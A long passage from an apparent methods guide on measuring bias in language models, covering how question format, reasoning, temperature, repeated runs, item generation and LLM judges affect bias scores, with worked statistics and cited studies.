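In the comparative format, P₊ is the share of valid answers that pick the plus target, averaged over the two orders. A Parity Gap of 0.65 means the model picked the plus target about 82% of the time. In the isolated format, P₊ is the "yes" rate for the plus target divided by the sum of both "yes" rates. The hiring assistant that recommends 73% of men and 63% of women would score 0.73/1.36 − 0.63/1.36, or about 0.07. An assistant that recommended 3% of men and 1% of women would score 0.50, although its bias gap is only 2 points. An assistant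 that recommended nobody would score 0, because a context with no "yes" answers counts as parity.

The table gives the smallest and largest gender gaps among the 10 core models, ignoring the sign.

| Benchmark | What the model has to choose in the comparative format | Isolated | Comparative |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | The odder of two sentences, one of which fits a stereotype | 0.23–0.45 | 0.51–0.65 |
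| RedditBias | The same, with sentences from Reddit | 0.02–0.16 | 0.51–0.82 |
| BBQ | Which of two people was, say, the secretary | 0.00–0.04 | 0.06–0.34 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should get a benefit, such as a kidney transplant | 0.01–0.05 | 0.03–0.77 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Who is more likely to have written an abusive text | 0.14–1.00 | 0.45–0.99 |

In 46 of the 50 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the comparative gap was larger and the two formats differed significantly. The isolated gaps were small on three benchmarks but not on StereoSet or DecodingTrust-Toxicity, so models don't always look fair when they consider one group at a time. Race is a clearer exception. When asked who wrote an abusive text, 8 of the 10 models had a larger racial gap in the isolated format. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.86 in that format and 0.09 in the comparative one.

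The direction of the gaps also varies. On DiscrimEvalGen the models mostly favoured women, and on DecodingTrust-Toxicity they attributed the abuse to men. The StereoSet question has its own validity problem, because a model that calls a schoolboy playing with dolls "odd" may only be reflecting what most people would find unusual. The rewriting changed the questions but not the sentences, so the faults that Blodgett and colleagues counted in StereoSet remain.

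Question format can determine whether larger models appear more biased. Among 12 models suited to the comparison, the correlation between model size and the gender gap on DiscrimEvalGen was 0.82 in the comparative format and 0.02 in the isolated format.

Most of the difference between formats disappeared when the prompt contained the answer. If the text shows that the man was taking the notes, models tend to name him as the secretary in either format. Format therefore matters most for questions that give the model little other information, and many bias benchmarks consist of such questions.

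### Reasoning makes the score larger and steadier

Marcuzzi and colleagues repeated the tests without step-by-step reasoning by making the model answer within five tokens. Most comparative scores dropped. On RedditBias, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.82 with reasoning and from −0.03 to 0.22 without it. Isolated scores mostly stayed small on RedditBias, BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, but on StereoSet and DecodingTrust-Toxicity they also fell for most of the core models. On StereoSet, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.65 to 0.00 in the comparative format and from about 0.38 to 0.01 in the isolated format.

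That zero may reflect a lack of valid answers rather than a lack of bias. The scoring rule also assigns parity to a context with no valid answers, and a model built to reason at length may not produce a valid answer in five tokens.

A bias score of zero can also come from a model that ignores the content of the options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare such a model to a student who always marks the first option. An examiner who swaps the options on half the papers will find that the student chose each side half the time, and may mistake this for balanced judgement. The researchers gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, which are not bias items but use the same forced choice between two letters. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 attempts, and in all 20 again after the options were swapped.

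DeepSeek-V4-Flash, run through a program that left it little room to reason, favoured the same letter in both option orders on each of 18 dilemmas. With reasoning enabled, this happened on only 22% of them, and an index of how firmly the model took sides rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Averaging over both orders cancels out a preference for a letter, which can make a model look neutral. Marcuzzi and colleagues also average this way, so some of the apparent fairness they found without reasoning could be the same artefact. Won and colleagues recommend that any near-neutral score be reported with the share of items on which the model's usual letter stays the same after the options are swapped. In their set-up, chance alone would produce a share of about a third, so only a clearly higher share is a warning sign.

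Marcuzzi and colleagues also tested how much the prompt's wording affected scores. They wrote three versions each of the opening line, answer instructions and closing line, and arranged the parts in two orders, for a total of 54 variants. Three of the smaller models answered all of them. Reasoning narrowed the spread of scores across the variants, especially in the comparative format, so a tester would need fewer variants to get a dependable average. The benchmark items stayed the same, so the result doesn't cover rewordings like those of Selvam and colleagues, who edited the items.

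With reasoning, the test was more reliable and measured more bias, but that doesn't establish which score was valid. Perhaps reasoning makes the model attend to the people instead of the letters, and the larger score is closer to its real preference. Or perhaps an instruction to reason towards a choice leads the model to use stereotypes to argue for one person when it would otherwise have had no settled preference. Either could make scores larger and steadier. A firm testing its own assistant can decide more simply, by testing with reasoning if the assistant reasons in use and without it if not.

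### Neutral options and claims of randomness

Many tests let the model decline to choose. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added "Prefer not to answer" as a third option, the core models chose it between 80% and almost 100% of the time on BBQ. On DiscrimEvalGen they chose it 38% to 98% of the time, and on StereoSet none chose it more than 20% of the time.

Some researchers count neutral answers as a sign of fairness, but the remaining answers could still favor one group. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined 88% of the time on DiscrimEvalGen, and its Parity Gap, which leaves out neutral answers, was 0.31 with or without the neutral option. On BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, the models' rankings by how often they declined had no significant relation to their rankings by gap.

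Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that a neutral option has only a marginal effect on preferences. Their conclusion fits the StereoSet results but hardly fits the BBQ results, where the gap shrank by at least 5 percentage points in 9 of the 10 models. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because a context in which the model always declines counts as parity.

Testers would do better to report both how often the model declines and how it chooses when it doesn't. Suppose an assistant declines in 950 of 1,000 cases, picks the man in 40 and picks the woman in 10. The gap between the rates for the man and the woman is 0.60 among the 50 cases where it chooses, but 0.03 across all 1,000. A firm that passes every declined case to a recruiter can use the smaller figure, though it should still worry about the 50 cases the model decided. The larger figure is more relevant if the firm's software keeps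 asking until it gets a name.

Free text has a similar effect, because a model writing its own answer can always say that it is impossible to tell. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on 360 BBQ questions about gender, presented as multiple choice, as statements to rate for agreement, and as open questions. The table shows the models' bias scores, in percentage points, for questions where the text doesn't give enough information to answer.

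| Model | Multiple choice | Agreement scale | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.8 | −0.1 | 9.2 |

Mistral looks the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. For questions that don't give enough information to answer, BBQ's score is the share of answers that wrongly name someone, multiplied by how strongly those answers lean towards the stereotype. Mistral named someone in 36.5% of its multiple-choice answers but only 2.5% of its free-text ones, which helps to explain the difference. Dividing each score by that share gives a lean of about 0.45 in multiple choice and 0.56 in free text. So Mistral answered far more often in free text that it couldn't tell, but there is no sign that the few answers that did name someone were less stereotyped. The model used to sort the free-text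 answers into categories also sometimes labelled a definite answer "unknown", which would also have lowered the score.

Gemma's average of −0.1 on the agreement scale is misleading for a different reason. About a quarter of its ratings strongly endorsed the stereotype, and almost as many were equally strong in the opposite direction, so they cancelled out.

Models forced to choose sometimes write that they are choosing at random. Marcuzzi and colleagues searched the answers for phrases like "coin flip" and checked whether the model picked the same target after the options swapped places. Random choices would match half the time, but on StereoSet the answers found by the search matched 59% to 82% of the time. The search terms included "uncertain" and "ambiguous", so the search probably also caught many answers that expressed doubt without claiming randomness. Another experiment avoided this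 problem by telling the models to answer randomly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's StereoSet gap stayed at 0.63, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 0.65 to 0.03. A model's claim to have chosen at random is therefore poor evidence that it did, although some models come close to random when the prompt asks them to.

### When a format effect is an error

If two versions of a test disagree, the test may be unreliable, or the versions may measure different things. One way to tell is to ask, before running the test, whether a model that met the chosen standard of fairness would have to answer both versions alike. If so, the versions should be interchangeable, and disagreement between them is unreliability. If the versions pose different tasks, they may measure different constructs, and both scores could be right.

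| Change | Same task? | What to do about a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Yes, if the new wording adds no hint about groups or testing | Treat it as unreliability; average over wordings and report the spread |
| Reordering the options | Yes | Treat it as unreliability; use all orders and report how often position decides |
| Forcing a choice between two people instead of judging each | No | Use the format that matches the real task |
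| Adding a neutral option | No, because a new answer becomes available | Report the neutral rate and the gap among the other answers |

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or to the fact that it was a test. A prompt with such a hint is not a paraphrase of one without it, and real users seldom include one. The isolated DiscrimEvalGen prompt that Marcuzzi and colleagues print ends by reminding the model that the individual is male. The comparative prompt has no such reminder, which might explain some of the difference between the formats on that benchmark.

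The order of the answer options can change a model's score, even though it changes nothing about the people described. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that Mistral's score on items about "the man" and "the woman" was 7.4 when "unknown" came first and the man second, and 30.7 when those two were swapped. The original BBQ varies the order from item to item without a fixed scheme, so a model's published score may depend partly on which items got which order. Models that judge other models' answers are also affected by the order of those answers.

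Forced choices and neutral options are harder to classify as changes of format or of task. Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that the two are not clearly separable. For example, their agreement scale puts the man and the woman in separate statements, so a model can agree that both are bad at maths, an answer it cannot give in multiple choice.

It helps to measure how unreliable the scores are within each format before comparing formats. On those same items, Mistral's multiple-choice score ranged from 7.4 to 30.7 depending on the order of the options, and its free-text score was 0.1. A test using only one order could not have shown that the free-text score is well below the whole multiple-choice range, and therefore that option order can't explain all of the difference between the formats.

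Morehouse and colleagues suggest treating such conflicts as information about when a bias appears, which psychologists call its boundary conditions. In their example of name-and-job pairings and résumé scores, the difference between the two results may be more useful than their average. But this makes sense only for differences that remain after the tester has accounted for wording and order.

### Does a forced choice reveal a preference or create one?

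Marcuzzi and colleagues think that comparison exposes a bias the model already has, and recommend it to researchers as a stress test. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses forced choices for a similar purpose. It asks a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, accepts only "A" or "B", swaps the order of the options, and builds a set of preferences from many answers. With this method, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in Pakistan above those in China, and those in China above those in the United States.

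Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged that finding. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and again found that it favoured some countries. When they added a fifth point, "no preference", the model chose it for every pair. They argue that the test's format largely produced the preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) takes a similar view. When 24 models were allowed to answer that two options were equal or that it depended, they did so in 48% to 100% of questions about what they would prefer in principle.

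Forced choices seem unlikely to create a preference that a model didn't already have. A model with no preference should choose each side about equally often, but the models in the comparative tests tended to favor the same side over many runs and in both orders of the options. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that comparative scores on RedditBias and CrowS-Pairs correlated above 0.87 across models for gender, race and religion. Isolated scores seldom correlated significantly, partly because they were all close to zero. The agreement between comparative scores is convergent evidence, but both benchmarks used the same forced-choice question, so part of the agreement may reflect how each model handles forced choices in general.

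A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model has no preference, since a developer may have trained it to give one whenever a question sounds sensitive. Findings also differ on how question format affects measured bias. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which cultural effects grew stronger without fixed options and another in which answers stayed fairly consistent. It also repeats a warning from survey research that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

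The two readings are easier to reconcile if the preference is real but tiny. Imagine that an assistant effectively rates a man's application at 8.1 and an identical one from a woman at 8.0, and approves anything above 7. In the isolated format it approves both, and the Parity Gap is 0. If it has to pick one, it picks the man every time, and the gap is 1. The preference is 0.1 points in both formats, and a gap of 1 gives almost no indication of its size. The gap does show that the woman would be rejected if the firm had one place to fill and let the assistant choose.

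Whether a test that asks a model to choose is valid depends on whether ordinary use ever calls for that choice. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a hiring test of 18 models, had the models compare résumés in pairs, in both orders and with ties allowed, but acknowledges that real recruiters may evaluate candidates independently. The format can change the measured preferences even when the documents are the same. Khan and colleagues had models either compare two versions of a cover letter or rate each one separately, and the preferences differed significantly between the two formats on three of the six cultural dimensions they studied.

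The software around a model can also determine whether it makes a forced choice at all. Won and colleagues put each dilemma to Claude Opus 4.8 many times. The model refused to choose in 10.3% of attempts through Anthropic's API and in none through the company's subscription client. The API refusals stopped when the researchers added a system prompt typical of AI agents. A tester who leaves out a firm's system prompt may therefore record refusals that the firm would never see, or miss refusals that it would see.

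A firm should rely mainly on the isolated format if it interviews everyone its assistant approves, and on the comparative format if it asks the assistant to choose between finalists. Many firms use a process between these two. For example, the assistant may score each application separately, and a recruiter then calls the five applicants with the highest scores. The assistant never compares applicants, but a difference of 0.1 can still decide who gets a call. An isolated test that records only yes or no would miss that difference, so the tester should record the scores and check who ends up in the top five.

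## Measuring variation between repeated runs

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The hiring assistant might recommend Emily Clarke on Monday and reject her on Tuesday, with no update to the model in between. Testers need to know how much this variation can change a score, and whether adding runs or adding items is the better way to reduce it.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

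Most of the variation comes from sampling. Each randomly drawn token affects every later one, because the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the text so far. Two answers about Emily Clarke might share their first eight words, then continue with "strong" in one and "adequate" in the other, and can easily end in different recommendations. A model that reasons at length draws thousands of tokens before it answers, so its runs have many chances to diverge.

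Temperature zero removes the random draws, but runs can still differ. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 in total, which it would round to 1,010.

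Real chips keep more digits, but they also do billions of additions for each token. Providers process many users' prompts together in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the chip splits up its sums. The scores for the next token may therefore differ very slightly between runs. Usually this has no effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and that can change the rest of the answer.

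In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using four temperatures and five sampling seeds. At temperature zero, the seed should make no difference. But Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same answer across all five seeds for only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. Larsen considers rounding in batched processing the likely cause, but did not confirm this by rerunning the models with settings that force the same order of additions.

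The models' decisions varied much less than their wording. At temperature zero, the label for an answer (refused, partly complied or complied) changed between seeds for 5% of requests to Llama and 9% of requests to Qwen, and a few of those changes came from the judge. At temperature 1, the label changed for 24% of requests to Llama and 23% to Qwen. These rates may not carry over to the hiring assistant, because they describe refusals rather than hiring decisions and all four models were small. But they show that a tester can't assume temperature zero makes a model deterministic.

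Fixing the sampling seed doesn't guarantee identical answers either, since the same random draw can pick a different token if the probabilities have shifted slightly. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) reports that most providers' interfaces either lack a seed setting or stop giving the same results when the provider changes its infrastructure. Testers may also be unable to choose the temperature. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models accept only temperature 1.

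Potatmitis and colleagues ran each of their set-ups 30 times on tasks such as arithmetic puzzles, coding and sonnet writing. For some set-ups, they also changed the temperature, and scores at zero varied about as much as scores at 0.7, and sometimes more. They conclude that random draws are not the main source of the variation. However, many of their set-ups call the model several times to produce one answer, so small early differences can grow. Results from a test that asks for a single "yes" or "no" may vary much less.

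Repeated runs can also agree because the system returns a stored response instead of generating a new one. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks that use a model as judge, sent repeated requests through a gateway, a service that passes prompts on to models. For 99.8% of the repeats, the gateway returned a copy of an earlier response. Anyone who took those copies for fresh answers would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the copies because the study's logs recorded an identifier for each response, which is an easy precaution for bias tests too.

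### What temperature zero does to a bias gap

Temperature zero makes runs agree more often, but it can also hide a gap, as it did with the hiring assistant earlier.

If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for men and 0.6 for equally qualified women, sampling shows a gap of 0.30, while greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, shows a gap of 0. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a bias. If a model choosing between a man and a woman picks the man with probability 0.55, greedy decoding picks him every time. Both greedy results would be almost perfectly reliable across repeated runs, even though they misrepresent the size of the bias.

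When the applications vary, the gap measured with greedy decoding reflects only those where changing the name moves the probability of "yes" across one half, so it depends on how many borderline applicants the tester included. The gap measured with sampling reflects changes in probability of any size.

Bias results also changed with generation settings in much older models. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue sentences about women and men, scored the results for toxicity with a program, and divided the women's average by the men's. With ten-token continuations, the texts about women were slightly more toxic at temperature 1.0, but the texts about men were more toxic at 0.6. Greedy decoding gave unusually high ratios. Texts about Sikhism scored 18 times as toxic as texts about Hinduism after 10 tokens,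 but only 3.8 times after 40. Part of this variation may come from using ratios, which can change widely when the denominator is close to zero.

A year earlier, *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) had found nearly the opposite. On three measures where zero means no bias, greedy decoding made GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet look less biased than sampling did. Greedy text is also less varied, and Sheng and colleagues warn that none of the measures account for this. If a model writes nearly the same sentence about everyone, the groups will look alike. The two studies used different measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither supports a simple rule that greedy decoding raises or lowers measured bias.

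Temperature 0 can exaggerate a preference that a model also shows at higher temperatures. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit 1,000 times at each of three temperatures. A fair choice would give each digit 10% of the time. GPT-4o answered 7 every time at temperature 0, about 70% of the time at 0.7, and about 40% of the time at 1.5. When they asked it to choose at random between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, it picked Biden almost every time at temperature 0 and still more than half the time at 1.5.

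If the model reasons before answering, the greedy answer may not be its usual one, because the most probable token at each step need not lead to the most probable conclusion. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, report a school arithmetic problem that Qwen2-7B got right with greedy decoding, although 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. They also found that the choice of decoding method could reverse a ranking. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B narrowly beat Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lost with sampling (16.1 to 18.4). These tests measure ability, but a ranking of models by bias could reverse in the same way.

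A firm should therefore test its assistant at the temperature the product uses, and collect more answers to make up for any extra variation.

Testers who can see a model's probabilities may not need repeated runs. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, had models label sentences in which only the name of a politician, country or company changed. Instead of sampling a label, they used the model's probability for each label to compute an average score. In the example above, this method would give the gap of 0.30 from one pass per application, with no sampling noise. It suits models that answer immediately. If a model reasons first, the probability of "yes" depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so the tester still needs repeated runs.

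### How many items, and how many runs?

For a yes-or-no decision, the gap on one item in one run can be 1 (the assistant recommends only the man), −1 (only the woman) or 0. Its average over many runs differs from item to item, and the variance of those averages is the item variance. The run variance is how much the gap on a single item changes from run to run. If a tester runs I items R times each, and all the draws are independent, then

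variance of the mean gap = item variance / I + run variance / (I × R)

The standard error is the square root of this. Suppose the item variance is 0.04, so the gaps on individual items have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the run variance is 0.5. That run variance is about the maximum, because each gap involves two yes-or-no answers, and each answer has a variance of at most 0.25.

| Design | Pairs of answers | Item part | Run part | Standard error |
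|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items, 1 run | 50 | 0.0008 | 0.0100 | 0.104 |
| 50 items, 25 runs | 1,250 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.035 |
| 50 items, endless runs | Unlimited | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.028 |
| 500 items, 1 run | 500 | 0.00008 | 0.0010 | 0.033 |

With 50 items run once, the standard error is over 10 points, so the tester could not tell a 10-point gap from no gap. Running the same items 25 times cuts the standard error to 3.5 points. Writing 450 more items and running all 500 once gives a slightly smaller error with fewer than half as many answers.

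More runs on the same 50 applications cannot bring the standard error below √(0.04/50), or 0.028, because they don't reduce the sampling error from using these 50 instead of others.

This floor matters only if the tester wants to generalize to other applications. If a regulator had an official set of 50 applications and asked only how an assistant treats those, the item part would not count as error. The standard error for 25 runs would be 0.020, and further runs would keep lowering it.

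New items cost more than new runs, because someone has to write and check them. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per item is

R = √(run variance / item variance × cost of writing an item / cost of a run)

With the variances above, if an item costs eight times as much to write as to run once, the best number of runs per item is √(12.5 × 8), or 10. If suitable items are free, one run each is best.

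A tester needs a pilot with at least two runs per item to estimate the run variance and the item variance. The run variance is the variance between an item's runs, averaged over the items. The variance of the items' averages overstates the item variance because each average contains some run noise, so the tester subtracts the run variance divided by the number of runs per item. For example, if 50 items are run five times each, the run variance is 0.5, and the variance of the items' averages is 0.14, then the item variance is 0.14 − 0.5/5, or 0.04.

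A tester who runs an evaluation only once can compute a standard error from the spread across items, but can't tell how much of that spread comes from variation between runs. Anand makes a similar point about benchmarks that use judges, and found in an audit of 628 papers that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt in most cases, and more at high temperatures, to find out what a model usually does with each prompt. A single answer from Llama matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the single answer was one of the five. A firm that wants to know whether its assistant would reject a particular applicant should likewise run that application several times. To measure an average gap,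 it is usually better to spread the calls over more applicants.

Keeping the two versions of each application paired in the analysis also reduces the error. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and flagged 52 biases using a test that compares paired decisions. When they put 95% intervals around the same effects, 17 included zero. This is probably because they used a formula for two unrelated groups, which ignores that each pair shares the same qualifications.

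### Generalizability theory

The calculation above has two sources of variation. Generalizability theory extends it to any number of sources by splitting the error term, E, into a separate variance component for each source and each combination of sources.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method for researchers who use language models to grade learners' writing. The researchers first choose the object of measurement and list the conditions that should not affect the scores, such as the wording of the instructions. They then collect scores under every combination of these conditions and estimate how much each condition contributes to the variance. They use these estimates to predict how dependable a different design would be before running it.

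Kishore's worked example uses simulated data, so it shows how the method works, not how real models behave. Three models grade 120 pieces of writing, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs each. Repeated runs of the same model with the same wording agree very well (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But if a researcher would have been equally happy with another of the models or wordings, the generalizability coefficient for a single grade is only 0.74. This coefficient is the share of variance that reflects real differences between the pieces of writing. Five runs raise it to 0.78, and four grades spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

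The runs agree because each model and wording has its own quirks, which are the same every time. In a bias test, for example, a wording could happen to favour women.

To compare several hiring assistants on the same items, a firm needs three components: the variance between assistants, the run variance, and the interaction between assistants and items, which is how far particular items widen the gap for some assistants more than for others. (An item that widens the gap equally for all of them doesn't affect the comparison.) The error variance, the coefficient and the minimum detectable difference are then

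error variance = interaction variance / I + run variance / (I × R)

coefficient = variance between assistants / (variance between assistants + error variance)

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

Anand uses the last formula for benchmarks with judges, where the error variance has extra terms. The 2 accounts for error in both scores, and 1.96 gives the usual 95% level. Suppose the assistants' real gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier example, with an interaction variance of 0.04 and a run variance of 0.5.

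| Design | Coefficient | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items, 1 run | 0.19 | 29 points |
| 50 items, 25 runs | 0.68 | 10 points |
| 500 items, 1 run | 0.70 | 9 points |
| 5,000 items, 1 run | 0.96 | 3 points |

Even with a coefficient of 0.70 and 500 items, two assistants whose measured gaps differ by 8 points could easily be equally biased. Another reason Anand prefers the minimum detectable difference is that the coefficient depends on the variance between systems, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen of them. In Anand's data, the interval around the minimum detectable difference was about 7% either way, while the interval around the variance between systems was more than 100%. A firm comparing only five assistants would have little reason to trust the coefficient.

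If the true difference between two assistants is exactly the minimum detectable difference, the test will find it only about half the time. Many researchers plan for an 80% chance, which takes a true difference about 1.4 times as large. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest gap that a test of one model has an 80% chance of detecting when the two versions of an application get different decisions in 20% of pairs. It is 8.9 points with 200 pairs and 3.1 points with 1,600. A tester who checks dozens of possible biases at once needs a stricter significance threshold to avoid false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the smallest detectable gap with 1,600 pairs to 4.6 points.

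If a wording shifts every assistant's gap by the same amount, it doesn't affect their ranking, but it can affect whether a gap falls within a fixed limit, as in the low-reading test. The theory therefore has a second coefficient that counts such shifts as error. In Kishore's example, this coefficient is 0.67 for a single grade, compared with 0.74 for the coefficient used for ranking.

Estimates of the variance components can be very rough when a condition has only a few versions. From four wordings, Kishore estimated a variance of 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write.

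Potatmitis and colleagues did a similar breakdown on real data. Differences between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variance in scores. This figure covers only cases where all of a run's scores move up or down together, so it can understate how much scores change when a test is repeated. If a model gets one question right in the first run and a different one right in the second, that change is part of the roughly one quarter of the variance that they could not explain. Such changes tend to cancel out over many items, which is another reason to prefer adding new items to repeating runs.

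### Many calls, few names

The formulas assume that items are independent, but items in bias tests often aren't. Suppose a tester submits 5,000 pairs of applications but uses only two pairs of names, James and Emily Clarke and Robert and Susan Hill. The assistant may treat the Clarkes differently from the Hills for reasons other than gender, such as the class their names suggest. If the gender gap varies between name pairs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the Clarkes' deviation from the average gap affects all 2,500 of their results.

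With the earlier variances, a tester who ignored this would report a standard error of √(0.54/5,000), or 1.0 point. The correct figure is √(0.0025/2 + 0.54/5,000), or 3.7 points. Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters, and have a formula for how many independent observations they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of results, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. In this case ρ is only 0.0046, but because each cluster has 2,500 results, the 5,000 pairs give about as much information as 400 independent ones. With 100 pairs of names and the same number of calls, the standard error would be 1.2 points.

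The simplest remedy is to compute the gap for each pair of names and treat those gaps as the data. The tester with the Clarkes and the Hills then has two data points, which accurately reflects how much evidence the test provides about names in general. If results cluster in more than one way, for instance by name and by résumé, a statistical model with a term for each accounts for the clustering.

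Job postings can form clusters too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests for racial bias with 24,024 pairs of résumés, four for each of 6,006 job postings. If the racial gap depends on the job, the four pairs for one posting partly repeat each other, and the study has between 6,006 and 24,024 independent observations, which is still plenty.

The problem is more serious when a very large number of data points comes from a short list. Elbouanani and colleagues describe their audit as the largest so far, with 1.9 billion data points. These come from combining 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and a list of countries with about 1,000 sentences per task, 16 models, three languages and four prompts. They report that models favour left-wing politicians over right-wing ones. The sample for that claim is at most 984 politicians, and adding more sentences about the same people would not make it larger.

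### The seed used to generate the items

Many testers now have a language model write their items. That model also samples its text, so a different seed produces a different test. Repeating the finished test won't reveal this variation, because the items stay the same.

Arcuschin and colleagues measured how much the results of their hiring test vary between repeated runs. In the test, a language model rewrites each of about 1,336 résumés into two versions that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's gender. For nine such differences, they had the model write all the versions again with three different seeds, and gave each set to Gemma 3 12B at temperature zero. The effects had a mean standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points across the three seeds.

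| Version the model favoured | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicant | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Female applicant (gender) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Female applicant (gender identity) | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Applicant who speaks Spanish | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

None of the nine effects changed direction, and Arcuschin and colleagues consider the procedure stable enough. That is fair for identifying which group the model favours, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The nine effects averaged only about 1.9 points, and a standard deviation of 0.64 is a third of that. A team that used only the last seed would have reported almost no effect of gender on the second row's measure.

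They attribute all of the spread to the rewriting because they assume that Gemma, at temperature zero, always gives the same answer to the same item. Larsen's results for other small models suggest that some of the spread may come from Gemma itself. Running one set of items twice would have shown whether it does.

Testers can treat the generation seed as one more source of variation by generating items with several seeds and averaging the results. With three seeds, a standard deviation of 0.64 would add about 0.4 points to the standard error. An increase of that size matters little to a firm looking for a 10-point gap, but a lot to anyone studying 2-point gaps.

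The choice of seed can also affect whether a study reports a bias at all. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their whole procedure on loan applications with five seeds, including the step where a model suggests which biases to test. They found a gender bias in all five runs, but a bias in favour of ethnic minorities in only two. They found no bias in the opposite direction in any run, so the other three runs probably missed a small effect. A team that did only one of those three runs might have reported no ethnic bias.

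## Checking the judge that scores the answers

A program can count how often the hiring assistant answers "yes", but someone has to read a rejection letter to decide whether it is demeaning. Expert readers are slow and expensive, as RAND points out in a report on automated grading. Many testers therefore use a second language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a written description of what to look for. The judge also makes mistakes, which become part of the bias score.

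### How a judge's mistakes become a bias gap

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 rejection letters to men and 1,000 to women, and none of them is demeaning. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the men's letters and 12% of the women's, perhaps because it labels "we were charmed by your application" condescending only when the letter begins "Dear Emily". The tester then reports a gap of 7 percentage points. A second run will also give a gap of about 7 points, because the judge will make the same kind of mistake again.

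Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the equation behind this. Fiedler writes it for right and wrong answers, but it holds for any yes-or-no label. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of biased answers it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of harmless answers it passes. If the true share of biased answers is θ, the judge flags a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

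If no letters are demeaning, the true rate θ is 0 and every flag is a mistake. If the judge's sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ are each the same for both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1 (Youden's J). For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would turn a 10-point gap into 7.5 points. A judge that errs equally for both groups therefore understates a gap, but on average it doesn't create one unless its error rates differ by group.

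False flags matter most when biased answers are rare. If 2% of letters are demeaning, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, almost three-quarters of the letters it flags are harmless. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge labelled 7,838 texts that people had already checked for hate speech. It missed 270 that they had called hateful and flagged 748 that they had called harmless, about 18% of the harmless texts.

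Some evidence suggests that false flags are more common for some kinds of text than others. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which software flagged African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other text. In their own experiment, four judges read 3,822 answers to questions about two named people, such as which of two employees lacked stamina, and decided whether each answer picked one of them or neither. The researchers then added typing errors and other noise.

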